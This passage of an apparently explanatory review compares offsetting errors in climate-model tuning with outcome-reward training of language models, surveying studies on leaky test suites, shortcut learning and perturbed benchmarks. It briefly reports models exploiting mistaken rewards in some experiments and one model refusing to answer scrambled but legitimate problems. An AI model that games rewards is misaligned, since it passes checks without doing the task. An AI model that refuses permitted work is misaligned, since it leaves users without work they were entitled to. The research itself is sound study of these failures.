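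Another probe classified copies of the model as early or late. It scored 0.93 using activity at the final answer, but barely beat chance using activity at the reasoning steps. The lack of change at the steps is more credible because the same method detected a change at the final answer. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR helps the model put its best reasoning first without changing the reasoning itself.

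That conclusion is broader than the evidence. A model could learn to make fewer mistakes without changing how it represents mistakes planted by someone else, so the result is compatible with a rise in sound solutions. The first copy was also saved at step 200, while the improvement in the run by Wen and colleagues began within 20 steps. Steps in the two runs differ in size, but an early change could have ended before the measurements started. Finally, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain.

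### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

The most careful test of what mistaken rewards do to a model comes from programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a trial in which the researcher specified the main analyses before seeing the data. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on 250 short programming tasks. Two groups of runs differed only in the tests a program had to pass to earn the reward. One group used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 100 per task.

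Many faulty programs passed the original tests. In the main model's runs, about 15 per cent of the programs rewarded for passing them failed the larger set of tests, and this share barely changed during training. The researcher examined all 2,821 such programs and judged 48 per cent to be wrong. Others failed for different reasons, such as faults in the larger set.

These mistaken rewards did little measurable harm. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the larger set of tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks. The statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin chosen in advance. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training, so the rewards seem to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit the tests.

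By contrast, persistent mistakes in the reward let wrong behaviour take over in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues and by Moya and colleagues. Those researchers had built in an error that was easy to repeat on every problem. Here, on the task with the largest lasting source of wrong programs, all 55 programs that the researcher confirmed as wrong were different, so there was no single error to learn.

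This pattern resembles the run by Ding and colleagues, in which the share of undeserved rewards also stayed level while the model improved, although the wrong programs here are not flawed positives. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth in the share of wrongly rewarded programs, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase for one of them. The main model's accuracy on new tasks rose by only 2 or 3 points under either set of tests, so there was little room for a difference to appear. A larger model that trained for longer would have more chances to find mistakes that earn rewards on many tasks.

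## How did climate models come to match observations through offsetting errors?

Climate models contain many approximate formulas with uncertain settings, and modellers adjust these settings until the model matches a few observed totals. An adjustment can improve the match by offsetting an error elsewhere in the model. Language models that learn from final answers can develop similar offsetting errors, but climate scientists have a great advantage in studying the problem because satellites measure some of the components as well as the totals.

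### Formulas for what the grid misses

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells, typically 25 to 300 kilometres across. It calculates the movement of air and water between cells from the equations of fluid mechanics. Many clouds are far smaller than a cell, so the model cannot simulate them individually. Instead it uses a parameterization, a formula that estimates the combined effect of small processes from the average conditions in the cell. A simple cloud parameterization uses a cell's humidity and temperature to estimate its cloud cover. A more elaborate one represents columns of warm, moist air rising from the surface.

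These formulas contain numbers that neither theory nor measurement determines precisely, such as how fast ice crystals fall or how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Modellers tune these numbers, adjusting them until the output is acceptably close to chosen observations. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that some modellers avoid the word "calibration" because they know that the adjustments also compensate for faults in the formulas, many of them unknown. Saravanan's book chapter *Tuning Climate: A Comedy of Compensating Errors* (2021) compares the models to the Leaning Tower of Pisa, where attempts to correct the lean often had unexpected effects that then needed compensating fixes of their own.

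### Why a few watts matter so much

The most important total is the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. Sunlight brings in about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet, day and night. Earth reflects about 100 of these watts and absorbs the other 240. It emits almost 240 watts to space as infrared radiation. The difference between absorbed and emitted energy, about 0.5 watts, mostly warms the ocean.

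A planet that absorbs more energy than it emits warms, and emits more as it warms, until the two are equal. So if a model's clouds reflect too little sunlight, its climate will settle at too high a temperature. According to Hourdin and colleagues, a change of 1 watt per square metre in the energy balance typically shifts a model's average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. The twentieth-century warming that models try to reproduce is only about 1 °C.

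Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat. Together these effects cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but the figure is uncertain by several watts. An error of 3 watts could move a model's temperature by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A model built from the best estimate of each part separately could easily have an unrealistic climate, so modellers choose cloud settings that give the right total. In models from three centres, for example, they scaled the speed at which ice crystals fall. When crystals fall faster, there is less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat.

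Simple algebra shows how this can hide errors. Suppose mistakes elsewhere in the model put its energy balance off by $E$, and changing setting $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$ changes the balance by $s_i\delta_i$. Tuning then looks for changes that satisfy

$$E + s_1\delta_1 + s_2\delta_2 + \dots + s_n\delta_n = 0.$$

With one setting, the solution is $\delta_1 = -E/s_1$, which cancels the error whatever its cause. With several settings, there is still only one equation, so many combinations give the same total.

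One known source of such errors is that many models save computing time by not calculating radiation at every time step. Hourdin and colleagues put the resulting error at several watts per square metre, while the energy balance has to be right to within a few tenths of a watt. A modeller who adjusts the clouds to balance the energy budget is therefore also compensating for this error.

Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues (2012) showed in *Tuning the climate of a global model* how much choice modellers have in tuning. They used the model of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, whose modellers often tune eight cloud settings, including the fall speed of ice and the rate at which clouds mix with the surrounding air. They presented three versions with different but plausible settings. The choice of settings affected the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling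 of carbon dioxide, less than they had expected. Versions with different cloud settings can therefore produce fairly similar warming, though three versions of one model are a small sample.

### What modellers adjust and what they aim for

Hourdin and colleagues report a survey of 23 modelling centres about tuning, conducted in August and September 2014. All but one centre said they adjusted settings to get properties such as a balanced energy budget. 65 per cent frequently adjusted the formulas for droplets and ice crystals, and 52 per cent frequently adjusted those for convection (rising air) and for cloud cover. Many also occasionally adjusted the reflectivity of snow and sea ice or the mixing of the ocean. The centres mostly tuned cloud physics and convection, which they also considered the most likely sources of error in their models.

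The questionnaire listed 26 possible targets, but the centres agreed on very few. Seventy per cent of the centres rated the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as decisive, and 26 per cent rated average surface temperature, the next most common choice, as decisive. Only 8 targets were very important or decisive for at least a third of the centres.

Every centre agreed at least somewhat that tuning was justified. Tuning to average temperature or the energy balance was accepted by 91 per cent of centres, while 74 per cent accepted tuning to atmospheric circulation and 70 per cent accepted tuning to sea ice extent or volume. These centres were attending a meeting about tuning, so they may have favoured it more than other centres.

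Climate modellers were divided over whether to use twentieth-century warming as a target. It was very important or decisive for 35 per cent, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all during development. Some regard the temperature record as valuable information about the model's settings, and others want to save it for an independent test. Saving it is hard in practice because every modeller already knows how much the planet has warmed, and a modeller who leaves a sensitive setting unchanged because the simulated warming already looks right has also used the record.

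### Clouds that are too few and too bright

Low clouds over tropical oceans are a good place to look for offsetting errors. The sunlight they reflect depends on how much of the ocean they cover and how bright they are, and satellites can measure both.

As a made-up example, suppose 400 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre of ocean. Clouds cover 30 per cent of it and reflect 40 per cent of the light that reaches them. Leaving aside the light that the ocean itself reflects, they send back 400 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 48 watts. A model with fewer, brighter clouds can give the same result:

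| | Clouds reflect 40% | Clouds reflect 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds cover 30% | 48 watts | 60 watts |
| Clouds cover 24% | 38 watts | 48 watts |

Real models make both errors, but the errors only partly cancel. In *The 'too few, too bright' tropical low-cloud problem in CMIP5 models*, Nam, Bony and colleagues (2012) compared satellite observations of the tropics with models from the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which centres around the world run the same experiments. Satellites don't detect every cloud, so the researchers used software that calculates what each satellite would have recorded flying over the model's atmosphere.

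Low clouds covered about 30 per cent of the tropics in the observations and less than that in all but one of the models. But for a given amount of low cloud, every model's clouds reflected too much sunlight. Having too little cloud offset only part of this error, so the models still overestimated the total cooling from reflected sunlight, which is about 46 watts per square metre in the tropics.

Nam and colleagues found a second offset. The models put too many high clouds above the low ones, and high clouds trap more heat. In the two ocean regions the researchers examined closely, near California and Hawaii, this extra heat brought the clouds' net effect closer to the observed value.

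Ten years later, Konsta, Dufresne and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in models from the project's next phase, in *Low-level marine tropical clouds in six CMIP6 models are too few*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median reflectance of low clouds was about 0.15 in the observations and between 0.25 and 0.4 in the models. Off the eastern shores of the tropical oceans, where the real cloud cover is almost complete, the models averaged about 70 per cent.

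Konsta and colleagues attribute the link between the two errors mainly to tuning for the energy balance. That makes sense, because a modeller whose clouds are too bright can restore the balance by reducing cloud cover. But they did not test this explanation by retuning a model, and they also discuss a physical cause that could produce both errors. Real clouds are patchy within a grid cell, and a model that ignores this can confine its cloud to too small an area and make it too dense there. Both errors would then come from one mistaken assumption, and correcting it would improve both cover and brightness. Under the strict definition, the errors would count as compensating only to the extent that they are separate mistakes.

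### The same warming for different reasons

The second case concerns aerosols, tiny airborne particles such as sulphates from burning coal. They cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter, but nobody knows exactly how much. Scientists measure an influence on the climate by its radiative forcing, the change it causes in the planet's energy balance. Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing, and aerosols have a negative one overall.

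Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for warming under a gradually increasing forcing. Written with positive quantities only, it is

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa + \alpha}.$$

Here $F$ is the total forcing, $\kappa$ is the heat the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming, and $\alpha$ is the extra energy the planet loses to space per degree of warming. A model with a small $\alpha$ has a high climate sensitivity, because it has to warm more to lose the same amount of extra energy.

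The table below shows three invented models with values typical of real ones. All have a greenhouse forcing of 2.4 watts per square metre and a $\kappa$ of 0.8. The values in the last column are based on doubling carbon dioxide adding 3.4 watts per square metre.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Aerosol forcing | Total forcing | Warming so far | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 0.75 °C | 2.1 °C |
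| B | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.5 | 0.75 °C | 2.8 °C |
| C | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.75 °C | 4.3 °C |

At most one of these models can be right, and the warming so far can't be used to tell which. If B is right, then C has compensating errors. Correcting only C's aerosol forcing would raise its warming to 0.94 °C, and correcting only its $\alpha$ would lower it to 0.60 °C. The three models would also project different amounts of warming in the future, when greenhouse gases are likely to outweigh aerosols by far more than they have so far.

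Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that the total forcing from human activity differed between climate models by a factor of two, and that models with higher sensitivity tended to have less of it. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold.

Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and total forcing in a newer group of models, CMIP3. Knutti then ran a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol forcings. The spread of simulated temperatures was about 20 per cent narrower when the two had a correlation of −0.5 than when they were unrelated. A correlation of −0.8 cut the twentieth-century spread by more than half. The offset therefore explains only a modest part of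 the CMIP3 models' agreement with one another.

The correlation doesn't prove that anyone adjusted aerosols to get the right warming, though Knutti thought it unlikely to be chance. Modellers also choose between formulas and forcing data and decide which uncertain effects to include, and those choices may depend on how well the results fit. Only 7 of the 23 CMIP3 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols. Adding just 0.5 watts per square metre of aerosol cooling to Knutti's simpler model spoiled the match with the observed warming, and restoring it required raising the average sensitivity by at least 2 °C. Knutti also suggested that the same cloud formulas might affect both sensitivity and aerosol cooling, in which case the two could offset each other without anyone intending it.

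Studies of later models disagree about whether the pattern persisted. *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios* (Forster, Andrews and colleagues, 2013) found no significant relationship between sensitivity and forcing in CMIP5, and no sign that modelling centres had adjusted aerosols to match the observed warming. Some models warmed too much. An average over many models could still miss offsetting errors in a few of them. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (2021) again reports an offset, in which models whose clouds amplify warming more strongly also have more cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds. Shared cloud formulas or a preference for models that reproduce past warming could explain this.

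### Why modellers tune anyway

Modellers defend tuning partly by arguing that they have no better choice. Observations are not accurate enough to determine every setting, and a model with an unbalanced energy budget drifts to an unrealistic temperature, which spoils much of the rest of its climate. Hourdin and colleagues call error compensation "probably unavoidable and desirable for current models", but they recommend that the final settings also be acceptable when compared with studies of individual processes.

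Physics also limits what tuning can do. Modellers adjust the uncertain formulas but not the equations of motion, and some errors persist whatever the settings. For example, many models produce a second band of heavy rain over the tropical Pacific, with one band on each side of the equator. Modellers have long known about such errors and would have removed them if tuning could produce any result they wanted. Improving one target also often makes another worse.

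Another part of the defence is that models match some observations that nobody tuned them to match. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt writes in *Tuning in to climate models* (2016) that many centres deliberately leave trends out of tuning so they can test the models against those trends. He also points out that the twentieth-century warming simulated by CMIP5 models ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, far too wide a range for the models to have been precisely tuned to match the observed warming. That is a good argument against precise tuning across the whole group, though a particular model may still match because of its developers' choices.

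Knutti notes that the case for people having caused most of the recent warming rests on patterns of warming across space and time, not just the global average. Natural causes fail to reproduce these patterns even if researchers inflate their effects. Knutti thinks the models' match with the observed average is neither surprising nor a problem, as long as people treat the observed warming as information that helped shape the models and not as an independent test of them.

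### How far the comparison with outcome reward goes

Tuning a climate model to match a few totals resembles training with an outcome reward because both adjust many internal settings to improve a few graded results. In both, correcting only one of two offsetting errors can worsen the score, as it did in Berkeley's tangent calculation. Hourdin and colleagues describe this effect in climate models, where a better formula for one process often worsens the match with observations because the old settings had compensated for the old formula's errors. Errors in a climate model's formulas recur in every simulation, so they are more like a faulty method a language model has learned than two slips in a single solution.

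Errors can offset each other more easily in a climate model than in most mathematics problems. The model's totals are continuous quantities that only have to match observations within some tolerance, so a modeller can cancel almost any small error by slightly adjusting another setting. A wrong step in a mathematics problem usually needs one particular second mistake to cancel it. Climate modellers also have only one planet to match, whereas an answer checker grades a language model on thousands of different problems, and two errors that cancel on one problem will often not cancel on the next. The climate cases show that matching totals can leave large offsetting errors in place, but because of these differences, we can't use them to estimate how common such errors are in language models.

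The comparison with language models is also limited because climate modellers know that they are tuning and can inspect what they change. CM3, a model from an American government laboratory, warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols made clouds more reflective and so cooled the climate too much. After its developers had settled on a final version, tests showed that the warming became more realistic if cloud droplets turned into rain at a smaller size. But the size needed was smaller than observations support, so the improvement would have depended on an unrealistic setting. The researchers could recognize this because droplet size is a physical quantity that they can compare with measurements, whereas most of a language model's billions of parameters have no known meaning that could be checked in this way.

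## What happens when the conditions change under which the errors cancelled?

If the shop in the delivery problem raises its fee from 5 to 8, the right answer becomes 68, but the faulty solution still gives 65. The wrong discount still raises the answer by 5, but leaving out the delivery fee now lowers it by 8.

This matters most if the model has learned the mistakes as a method. Suppose it always takes 18.75 per cent of the price instead of 25 per cent, which gives 15 on a price of 80, and always leaves out delivery. For a price $P$ and a fee $d$, the right answer is $0.75P + d$ and the method gives $0.8125P$, so its error is

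$$\frac{P}{16} - d.$$

The mistakes cancel when the price is exactly 16 times the fee:

| Price | Fee | Right answer | Faulty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 65 | 65 |
| 160 | 10 | 130 | 130 |
| 80 | 8 | 68 | 65 |
| 160 | 5 | 125 | 130 |

An answer checker would pass this method on every order from a shop whose fee is always a sixteenth of the price, but the method would nearly always fail on orders from other shops. This change in orders is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is fitted to and the cases it is used on.

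More generally, let $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$ be the effects of two errors on the answer in case $x$. A right answer in case $x_0$ means only that $e_1(x_0) + e_2(x_0) = 0$. Both effects could be large, and they could change differently as $x$ changes. If delivery becomes free, for example, the second error has no effect and the answer is off by the full 5 from the first. Some errors cancel in every case, as the two in Berkeley's tangent calculation did.

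### One present climate and three pasts

Climate models give a clear example of settings that agree on the cases used for tuning and disagree elsewhere. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, started from CM3, the American model that warmed too little over the twentieth century. By changing uncertain cloud settings, they built two alternatives, CM3w and CM3c. All three versions reach the observed energy balance, and their climates for 1981–2000 are almost indistinguishable. But they warm by very different amounts over the twentieth century:

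| Version | Cooling from aerosols' effect on clouds | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| CM3w | Weakest | 0.57 °C |
| CM3 | In between | 0.22 °C |
| CM3c | Strongest | About zero |
| Observations | | 0.53–0.59 °C |

Tuning had made the clouds bright enough in today's polluted air, but it had not determined how much darker they would be in the cleaner air of the nineteenth century. This darkening differed between the versions by up to 1.2 watts per square metre. With the values used earlier for the invented model B, the approximate warming formula from Hourdin and colleagues gives a difference in warming of 1.2 / (0.8 + 1.2) = 0.6 °C, about the gap between CM3w and CM3c.

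CM3w matches both the present climate and the past warming, but it depends on the unrealistically small droplet size mentioned earlier. Adding past warming to the graded totals would therefore have favoured a version with a known fault, presumably because that fault offsets another one somewhere in the model.

An August 2026 preprint by Stanford, Mahfouz and colleagues, *Towards Resolving Equifinality in Aerosol-Cloud Radiative Forcing Through Process-Level Constraints*, shows in more detail how a model's settings can match today's climate and still produce the wrong response to a change. The researchers varied two settings in a climate model from the US Department of Energy. One controls how readily cloud droplets merge into the first drizzle drops, and the other how readily those drops grow by sweeping up more droplets. The researchers treated the model's output under its standard settings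 as the observations, then looked for other pairs of settings that gave the same reflected sunlight and emitted heat, allowing an uncertainty of 2 watts per square metre for each. Because the observations came from the model itself, faults in its formulas could not explain any disagreement.

Many pairs of settings passed, and they lay along what the researchers call a "compensating ridge", which runs from clouds that rain rarely but heavily to clouds that rain often but lightly. A higher value of one setting makes up for a lower value of the other, much as a larger fee would have to go with a higher price in the delivery problem.

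The researchers then compared the model's clouds under the aerosol levels of about 1850 and of 2010. Most of the accepted pairs gave a change in the energy balance close to the true value of −0.78 watts per square metre, but a second cluster gave about −0.95. The pairs in the second cluster produced light, frequent rain and clouds with unusually little water. These clouds were fragile in the clean air of 1850, so adding aerosols increased their water by a large proportion.

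When the researchers also required the right amount of cloud water, the false cluster disappeared if they assumed an uncertainty of 5 or 20 per cent in that amount, but not at 50 per cent. Requiring the right rates of drizzle formation and growth removed it even at 50 per cent. But satellites can't measure those rates directly, and substitutes that they can measure, such as how often it rains, did not reliably remove it. This was also an easy case, with only two settings and a known truth, and Stanford and colleagues expect the ambiguity to be worse in models with more uncertain settings.

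If many combinations of settings fit the past, tuning may do little to improve predictions. Dommenget and Rezny (2018), in *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models*, tested this with many altered versions of a deliberately simple climate model. They found that tuning could improve the match with past climate without bringing the model closer to the true physics or significantly improving its projections. Tuning also introduced compensating errors between the model's components, which they expect to hamper later development.

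Dommenget and Rezny compared tuning with flux correction, an older technique in which modellers leave the formulas alone and add explicit corrections to the flows of heat or water. Flux correction worked well in most respects and did not create new offsets between components. It leaves the error in place, but anyone can see how large the correction is. They describe their work as a pilot study, and results from a simple model can't establish how much tuning helps a full one. However, Golaz and colleagues showed that a full model can have the same weakness.

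### Shortcuts that work on familiar cases

Machine-learning researchers have long known that models can be right for the wrong reasons. The usual cause is a shortcut, a single unsound rule that happens to give the right answer on familiar cases. A shortcut need not involve two cancelling errors, but it is just as vulnerable to a distribution shift.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to answer yes if the second sentence reused the words of the first. This shortcut often works, but "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer thanked the judge. On a new test of cases where the shortcut could mislead, models that scored well on the standard test did very badly when the right answer was no.

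Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in an image classifier that recognized horses partly by a photographer's tag, which appeared on many of the horse pictures in its training data. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

The closest parallel to the three versions of CM3 is a study by D'Amour and colleagues (2020). They trained groups of models in which only the random numbers used in training differed. The models in each group had almost the same score on ordinary test cases, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera that was not in the training data. A developer could not have used the ordinary scores to choose the model that would do best on the stress tests.

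### Changing the numbers, and changing the method

Researchers look for shortcuts in today's reasoning models by altering problems that the models can already solve. The simplest alteration is to change the names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study, made 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems in this way and found that accuracy fell across 25 models. The study took this as a sign that the models could not really reason.

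Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the tests on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also noticed that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and this accounted for half of the remaining cases. The other 12 models may also have been affected. With only 100 original problems, a model's starting score is uncertain by several points, so the test could easily miss a small fall. Still, the result undermines the claim that changing the numbers exposes a general failure to reason.

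*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that two methods in which a model writes a program to do the arithmetic did not make models more robust when the problems varied, although both had raised scores on fixed sets of problems. These methods should have helped if arithmetic slips were the main weakness, but running a program does not correct a problem that the model has set up wrongly.

Small changes that call for a different method are harder for models. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from a set of American school competition problems and had PhD students write two new versions of each. One version could be solved in the same way as the original, and the other could not, although its wording was almost the same. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the 18 models they tested:

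| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94 | 95 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92 | 91 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 62 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 | 58 | 39 |

One problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table, each of whom will give a presentation, are sitting next to one another. There are 120 possible groups of three, 10 of which are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. Only 2 of the 6 possible orders put the second presenter in the middle, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that the three must sit together and answered 1/12 to the altered version.

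The original solution is correct, but it was used on a problem it doesn't fit, so a reader who checked only its steps could not have predicted the failure. Mistakes of this kind explain only part of the fall in accuracy, because the altered problems are also harder. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the errors and attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's and 25 per cent of Claude's to memorized methods or answers.

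Accuracy falls further on variations of famous puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but OpenAI's o3 got 59.7 per cent of the variations right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.4 per cent. The models often gave the stock solution to the original puzzle. Some of the variations are odd, however, and a person might well object to them too. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting "a single fur wet", and the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variations to narrow down the possible answers.

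In the same study, GPT-4o also classified the reasoning steps of five smaller models. It labelled fewer than 6 per cent as drawing a correct conclusion from a flawed premise by coincidence. Its labels agreed with people's only 71 per cent of the time, so the figure is rough, but it again suggests that such coincidences are much rarer than plain mistakes.

By 2026 at least one leading model had become better at noticing when a familiar pattern doesn't apply. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions worded like riddles but with no trick. On average the models reasoned as if there were a trick in 49.7 per cent of these trials, compared with 82.7 per cent for real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro read most of the trick-free questions literally, while each of the other eight looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

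A fall in accuracy can also come from the alteration itself. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, including distorted syntax and visual encodings. Accuracy fell by an average of 53 per cent for Nvidia's small open model Nemotron-7B, while most closed models coped well. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy fell by 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer. A model that can't decode a scrambled problem, or declines to try, may still have solved the original with sound reasoning.

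*MemoReason* (2026) has a better control for this. It replaced the people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models to reason about the contents. The replacements changed the right answers to some of the questions. All nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answers had changed, but only three did on questions whose answers had stayed the same. If the unfamiliar names had only made the documents harder to read, the models should have done worse on both kinds of question. The difference suggests that the models were partly relying on memorized facts that were no longer true in the altered documents.

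### When is a flaw harmless?

There is good evidence that many flaws in reasoning don't affect whether the answer is right. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, 22 of the 24 flawed positives had an error that did not undermine the argument for the answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted models partway through their reasoning and altered what they had written. The models generally recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably, though interruptions near the start did more damage. But the researchers introduced these disruptions themselves, and a model may find it harder to recover from a mistake caused by its own misunderstanding.

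Whether a flaw is harmless also depends on the question. The physics solution used the same wrong formula for both factors of a product, so the product was bound to be right. If the question had asked for only one factor, the answer could have had the wrong sign.

Two tests help to tell harmless flaws from harmful ones. The first is to correct a single error, follow the consequences through, and see whether the answer changes. The second is to keep the faulty method and change the numbers. They can give different results:

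| Flaw | Correct one error | Change the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the delivery charge a sales tax | Still right | Still right |
| Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | Still right | Usually wrong |
| Berkeley's two errors | Wrong | Still right |
| Wrong discount and no delivery charge | Wrong | Usually wrong |

The mislabelled charge is harmless by both tests, unless someone copies the label into a tax return. The two errors Berkeley described are harmless for someone who only wants right answers, as long as nobody corrects just one of them. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is not harmless, because the method fails on most other fractions, even though correcting it leaves this answer unchanged.

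In practice, the second test is easier to run on a language model, because it needs only new problems and their answers. The Fields Model Initiative's 2026 *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* built on this idea by asking entrants to predict whether a model's right answer to an olympiad-level problem was robust or "spurious". *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) sets out the labelling rule, which applies to problems that a model always gets right in their original form. The answer is labelled robust if accuracy stays at 90 per cent or more under every type of rewrite, and spurious if accuracy falls to 75 per cent or less under any of them. Cases in between get no label.

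This definition is clear, but it would miss many compensating errors. All but one of the rewrite types keep the answer the same, and several change only the wording, names or spelling. A delivery problem with a new shop name still has a price of 80 and a fee of 5, so the faulty solution would still give 65 and could count as robust.

The exception is a rewrite that adds a premise contradicting the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that there is no solution. Ishraq and colleagues found that this rewrite determined most of the spurious labels on competition problems, although their breakdown covers only seven problems. In a separate test with contradictory versions of American competition problems, the small model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44 per cent of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Failing to check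 the question is a real weakness, but the same model could have solved the original problem with valid steps.

A rewritten problem can catch compensating errors only if it changes the quantities they depend on. In the delivery problem, if the price stays at 80 and the fee is a random whole number from 1 to 10, the faulty method gives the right answer one time in ten and passes two such tests one time in a hundred, so very few rewrites are needed to catch it. However, each new version needs its own reference answer. A formula can supply these for a shop's prices, but for many competition problems, someone has to solve the problem again whenever a number changes.

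## How do climate modellers look for offsetting errors?

Climate modellers can find errors that cancel in a total by checking its parts, so they test individual processes against detailed simulations. They also search for all the combinations of settings that fit the evidence, instead of stopping at the first. Both methods have exposed offsetting errors, but they need a trustworthy reference for the parts, which is often harder to get than one for the total.

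### Testing one process at a time

A global model applies its cloud formulas separately to each column of air, so modellers can run a single column alone. They fix the outside influences, such as the surface conditions and the large-scale winds. They then compare the resulting clouds with a large-eddy simulation of the same conditions, which covers a small area with a grid fine enough, at tens of metres, to calculate the air currents inside clouds directly. If the clouds differ, the likely cause is the column's cloud formulas or their settings. A mistake elsewhere in the global model, such as sea ice that is too reflective, can't hide the difference because the test leaves it out.

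In *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning* (2020), Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues applied this to LMDZ, the atmospheric part of a French climate model. They first rejected settings for which the single column did not match large-eddy simulations of several types of cloud, then tuned the global model using only the remaining settings. Column runs don't need a supercomputer, so this step discards bad settings with little computation.

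The French modellers had tuned by hand, which took more than two years and 15 successive versions of the model. For each version, they changed between 3 and 10 settings one at a time, which hides offsetting effects. Suppose that raising one setting adds 5 watts to the energy balance and raising another removes 5. Each change alone spoils the balance, so a modeller who tries them separately rejects both and never learns that the pair would have passed.

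The new procedure produced a model as good as the hand-tuned one and arrived at nearly the same values for three important settings. The modellers had also used column tests as a check during the hand tuning, which makes this agreement less surprising.

### Ruling out bad settings

To reject settings systematically, modellers use a method called history matching:

1. They choose which settings to vary, a plausible range for each, and a set of targets with a tolerance for each target.
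2. They run the model with a sample of combinations spread across the ranges, typically about ten runs for each setting.
3. They fit an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the results for any combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. They apply the emulator to 100,000 or more combinations and rule out those whose predicted results are too far from the targets.
5. They run the real model on a sample of the remaining combinations, refit the emulator and repeat.

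The measure of "too far" is called implausibility. For a combination of settings $\lambda$, let $\mu_i(\lambda)$ be the emulator's prediction for target $i$ and $\sigma_i(\lambda)$ its uncertainty. If the reference value is $r_i$ and the tolerance is $T_i$, the implausibility is

$$I(\lambda) = \max_i \frac{\lvert r_i - \mu_i(\lambda)\rvert}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(\lambda) + T_i^2}}.$$

Modellers rule out a combination if this value exceeds a cut-off, usually between 2 and 3. Including $\sigma_i$ keeps them from ruling out combinations that look bad only because the emulator is still inaccurate.

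In the made-up ocean example from earlier, the correct clouds cover 30 per cent of the ocean and reflect 48 watts per square metre. Suppose the tolerance for reflected sunlight is 3 watts and the cut-off is 3. In the first round, the emulator's uncertainty is 4 watts, so the divisor is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. By the second round, the uncertainty has fallen to 1 watt and the divisor to about 3.2. The last column adds cloud cover as a target, with a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points and an uncertainty of 0.8.

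| Clouds that the settings produce | Sunlight reflected | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2, with cloud cover as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover 30%, reflect 40% | 48 watts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover 24%, reflect 50% | 48 watts | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Cover 24%, reflect 40% | 38 watts | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The clouds that reflect 38 watts pass the first round of history matching but fail the second. The clouds that are too few and too bright would pass every round if reflected sunlight were the only target, and they fail only when cloud cover is also a target. History matching therefore can't expose offsetting errors without a target for at least one of the parts.

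If two combinations of settings fit equally well, history matching keeps both until evidence distinguishes them. An ordinary search for the best combination returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, and the modeller may never see the other. Applied to CM3, history matching could have kept all three versions that matched the present climate, and so revealed that this match did not determine the past warming.

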